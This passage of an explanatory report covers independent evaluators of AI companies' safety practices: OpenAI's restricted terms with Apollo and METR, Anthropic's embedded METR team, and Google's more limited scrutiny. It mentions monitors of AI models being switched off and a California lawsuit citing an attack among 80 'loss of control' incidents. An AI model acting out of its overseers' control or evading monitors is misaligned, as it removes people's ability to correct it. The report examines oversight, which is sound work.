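OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This arrangement improves on the summer exercise.

The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If there are no logs, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits the findings.

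Such a rule makes sense because one employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it works worst for questions that records rarely answer, such as why a manager overruled an objection. It also makes the company responsible for confirming testimony against itself.

#### The dispute over Altman's pledge

thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The projects are short, assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's assignment extremely narrow. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and had also asked to analyze internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller than METR's proposal.

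Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the terms as a retreat. All three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated grounds for firing them involved sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer. Their dismissal may bias the researchers, but they also know how the negotiations went. Even if the firings were justified, they may make other employees more cautious with assessors.

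Goodfire's independence is also in doubt, because its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. thezvi compares its role to contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says it developed the procedures with the assessors' input, in a field with no standard rules yet. It says the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies promised independent assessments. thezvi thinks OpenAI may well be meeting that commitment, but notes that it didn't mention Altman's pledge. The access is clearly too limited to fulfill the chief executive's pledge, and OpenAI would have to widen it considerably in later phases.

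### Anthropic's evaluators and Google's position

Anthropic's terms are closer to what Amodei and Altman promised. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that a six-person METR team had started work with employee-like access. The team has office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but it cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

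METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. This contrasts markedly with OpenAI's attestation rule. McCandlish said METR's November study was separate work that began well before this arrangement, so its heavy redactions don't show how Anthropic will apply the new terms.

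Anthropic has looser arrangements with other evaluators, who have less access and less freedom to publish. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

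Anthropic compares evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but says the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

Google has accepted more limited outside scrutiny. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, it was one of four companies, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, that let METR test internal models early in 2026. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it could read the models' raw chains of thought and received private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which private information it could publish. METR designed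 the exercise to be repeated periodically, but that is different from having a team inside Google. Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but that support didn't commit it to admitting evaluators.

### What evaluators can't settle

Evaluators depend on the company's cooperation, but a court can order it to hand over records. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations, but the case could make public documents that no assessor has permission to publish.

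Lawsuits and embedded teams are unlikely to settle whether a company chose the right research. METR's agreement that Opus 4 posed little risk depended a good deal on the model's limited abilities, and that conclusion would have been just as sound if Anthropic had spent its alignment budget badly. Apollo might find that OpenAI's monitors work well without learning whether building an automated researcher was a good way to solve alignment.

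Outsiders have difficulty judging the labs' research priorities, partly because nobody can rerun the past three years with different ones. The reviewers also come from much the same circle as the people they review. METR developed the idea behind Anthropic's scaling policy with Karnofsky, who later co-wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed. Josh Engels joined METR from Google DeepMind's safety team. This familiarity helps, because asking good questions about the chain of thought requires understanding how models are trained. But such reviewers are probably better at finding a weak argument than at rejecting an approach they share. Yudkowsky and Soares did reject OpenAI's approach in 2022, but they were working from its public plan.

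A company could still make its priorities easier to judge by asking several outside researchers with different views to rank its proposed projects before it chose among them. It could then publish the rankings alongside its own choices and compare both with the results a few years later. The researchers would need to know how many people and chips each project would get. Anthropic says it can't publicly share information about computing power, and no independent party has resolved the dispute over Superalignment's promised 20%. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's records of chip use could have checked how much the team received.
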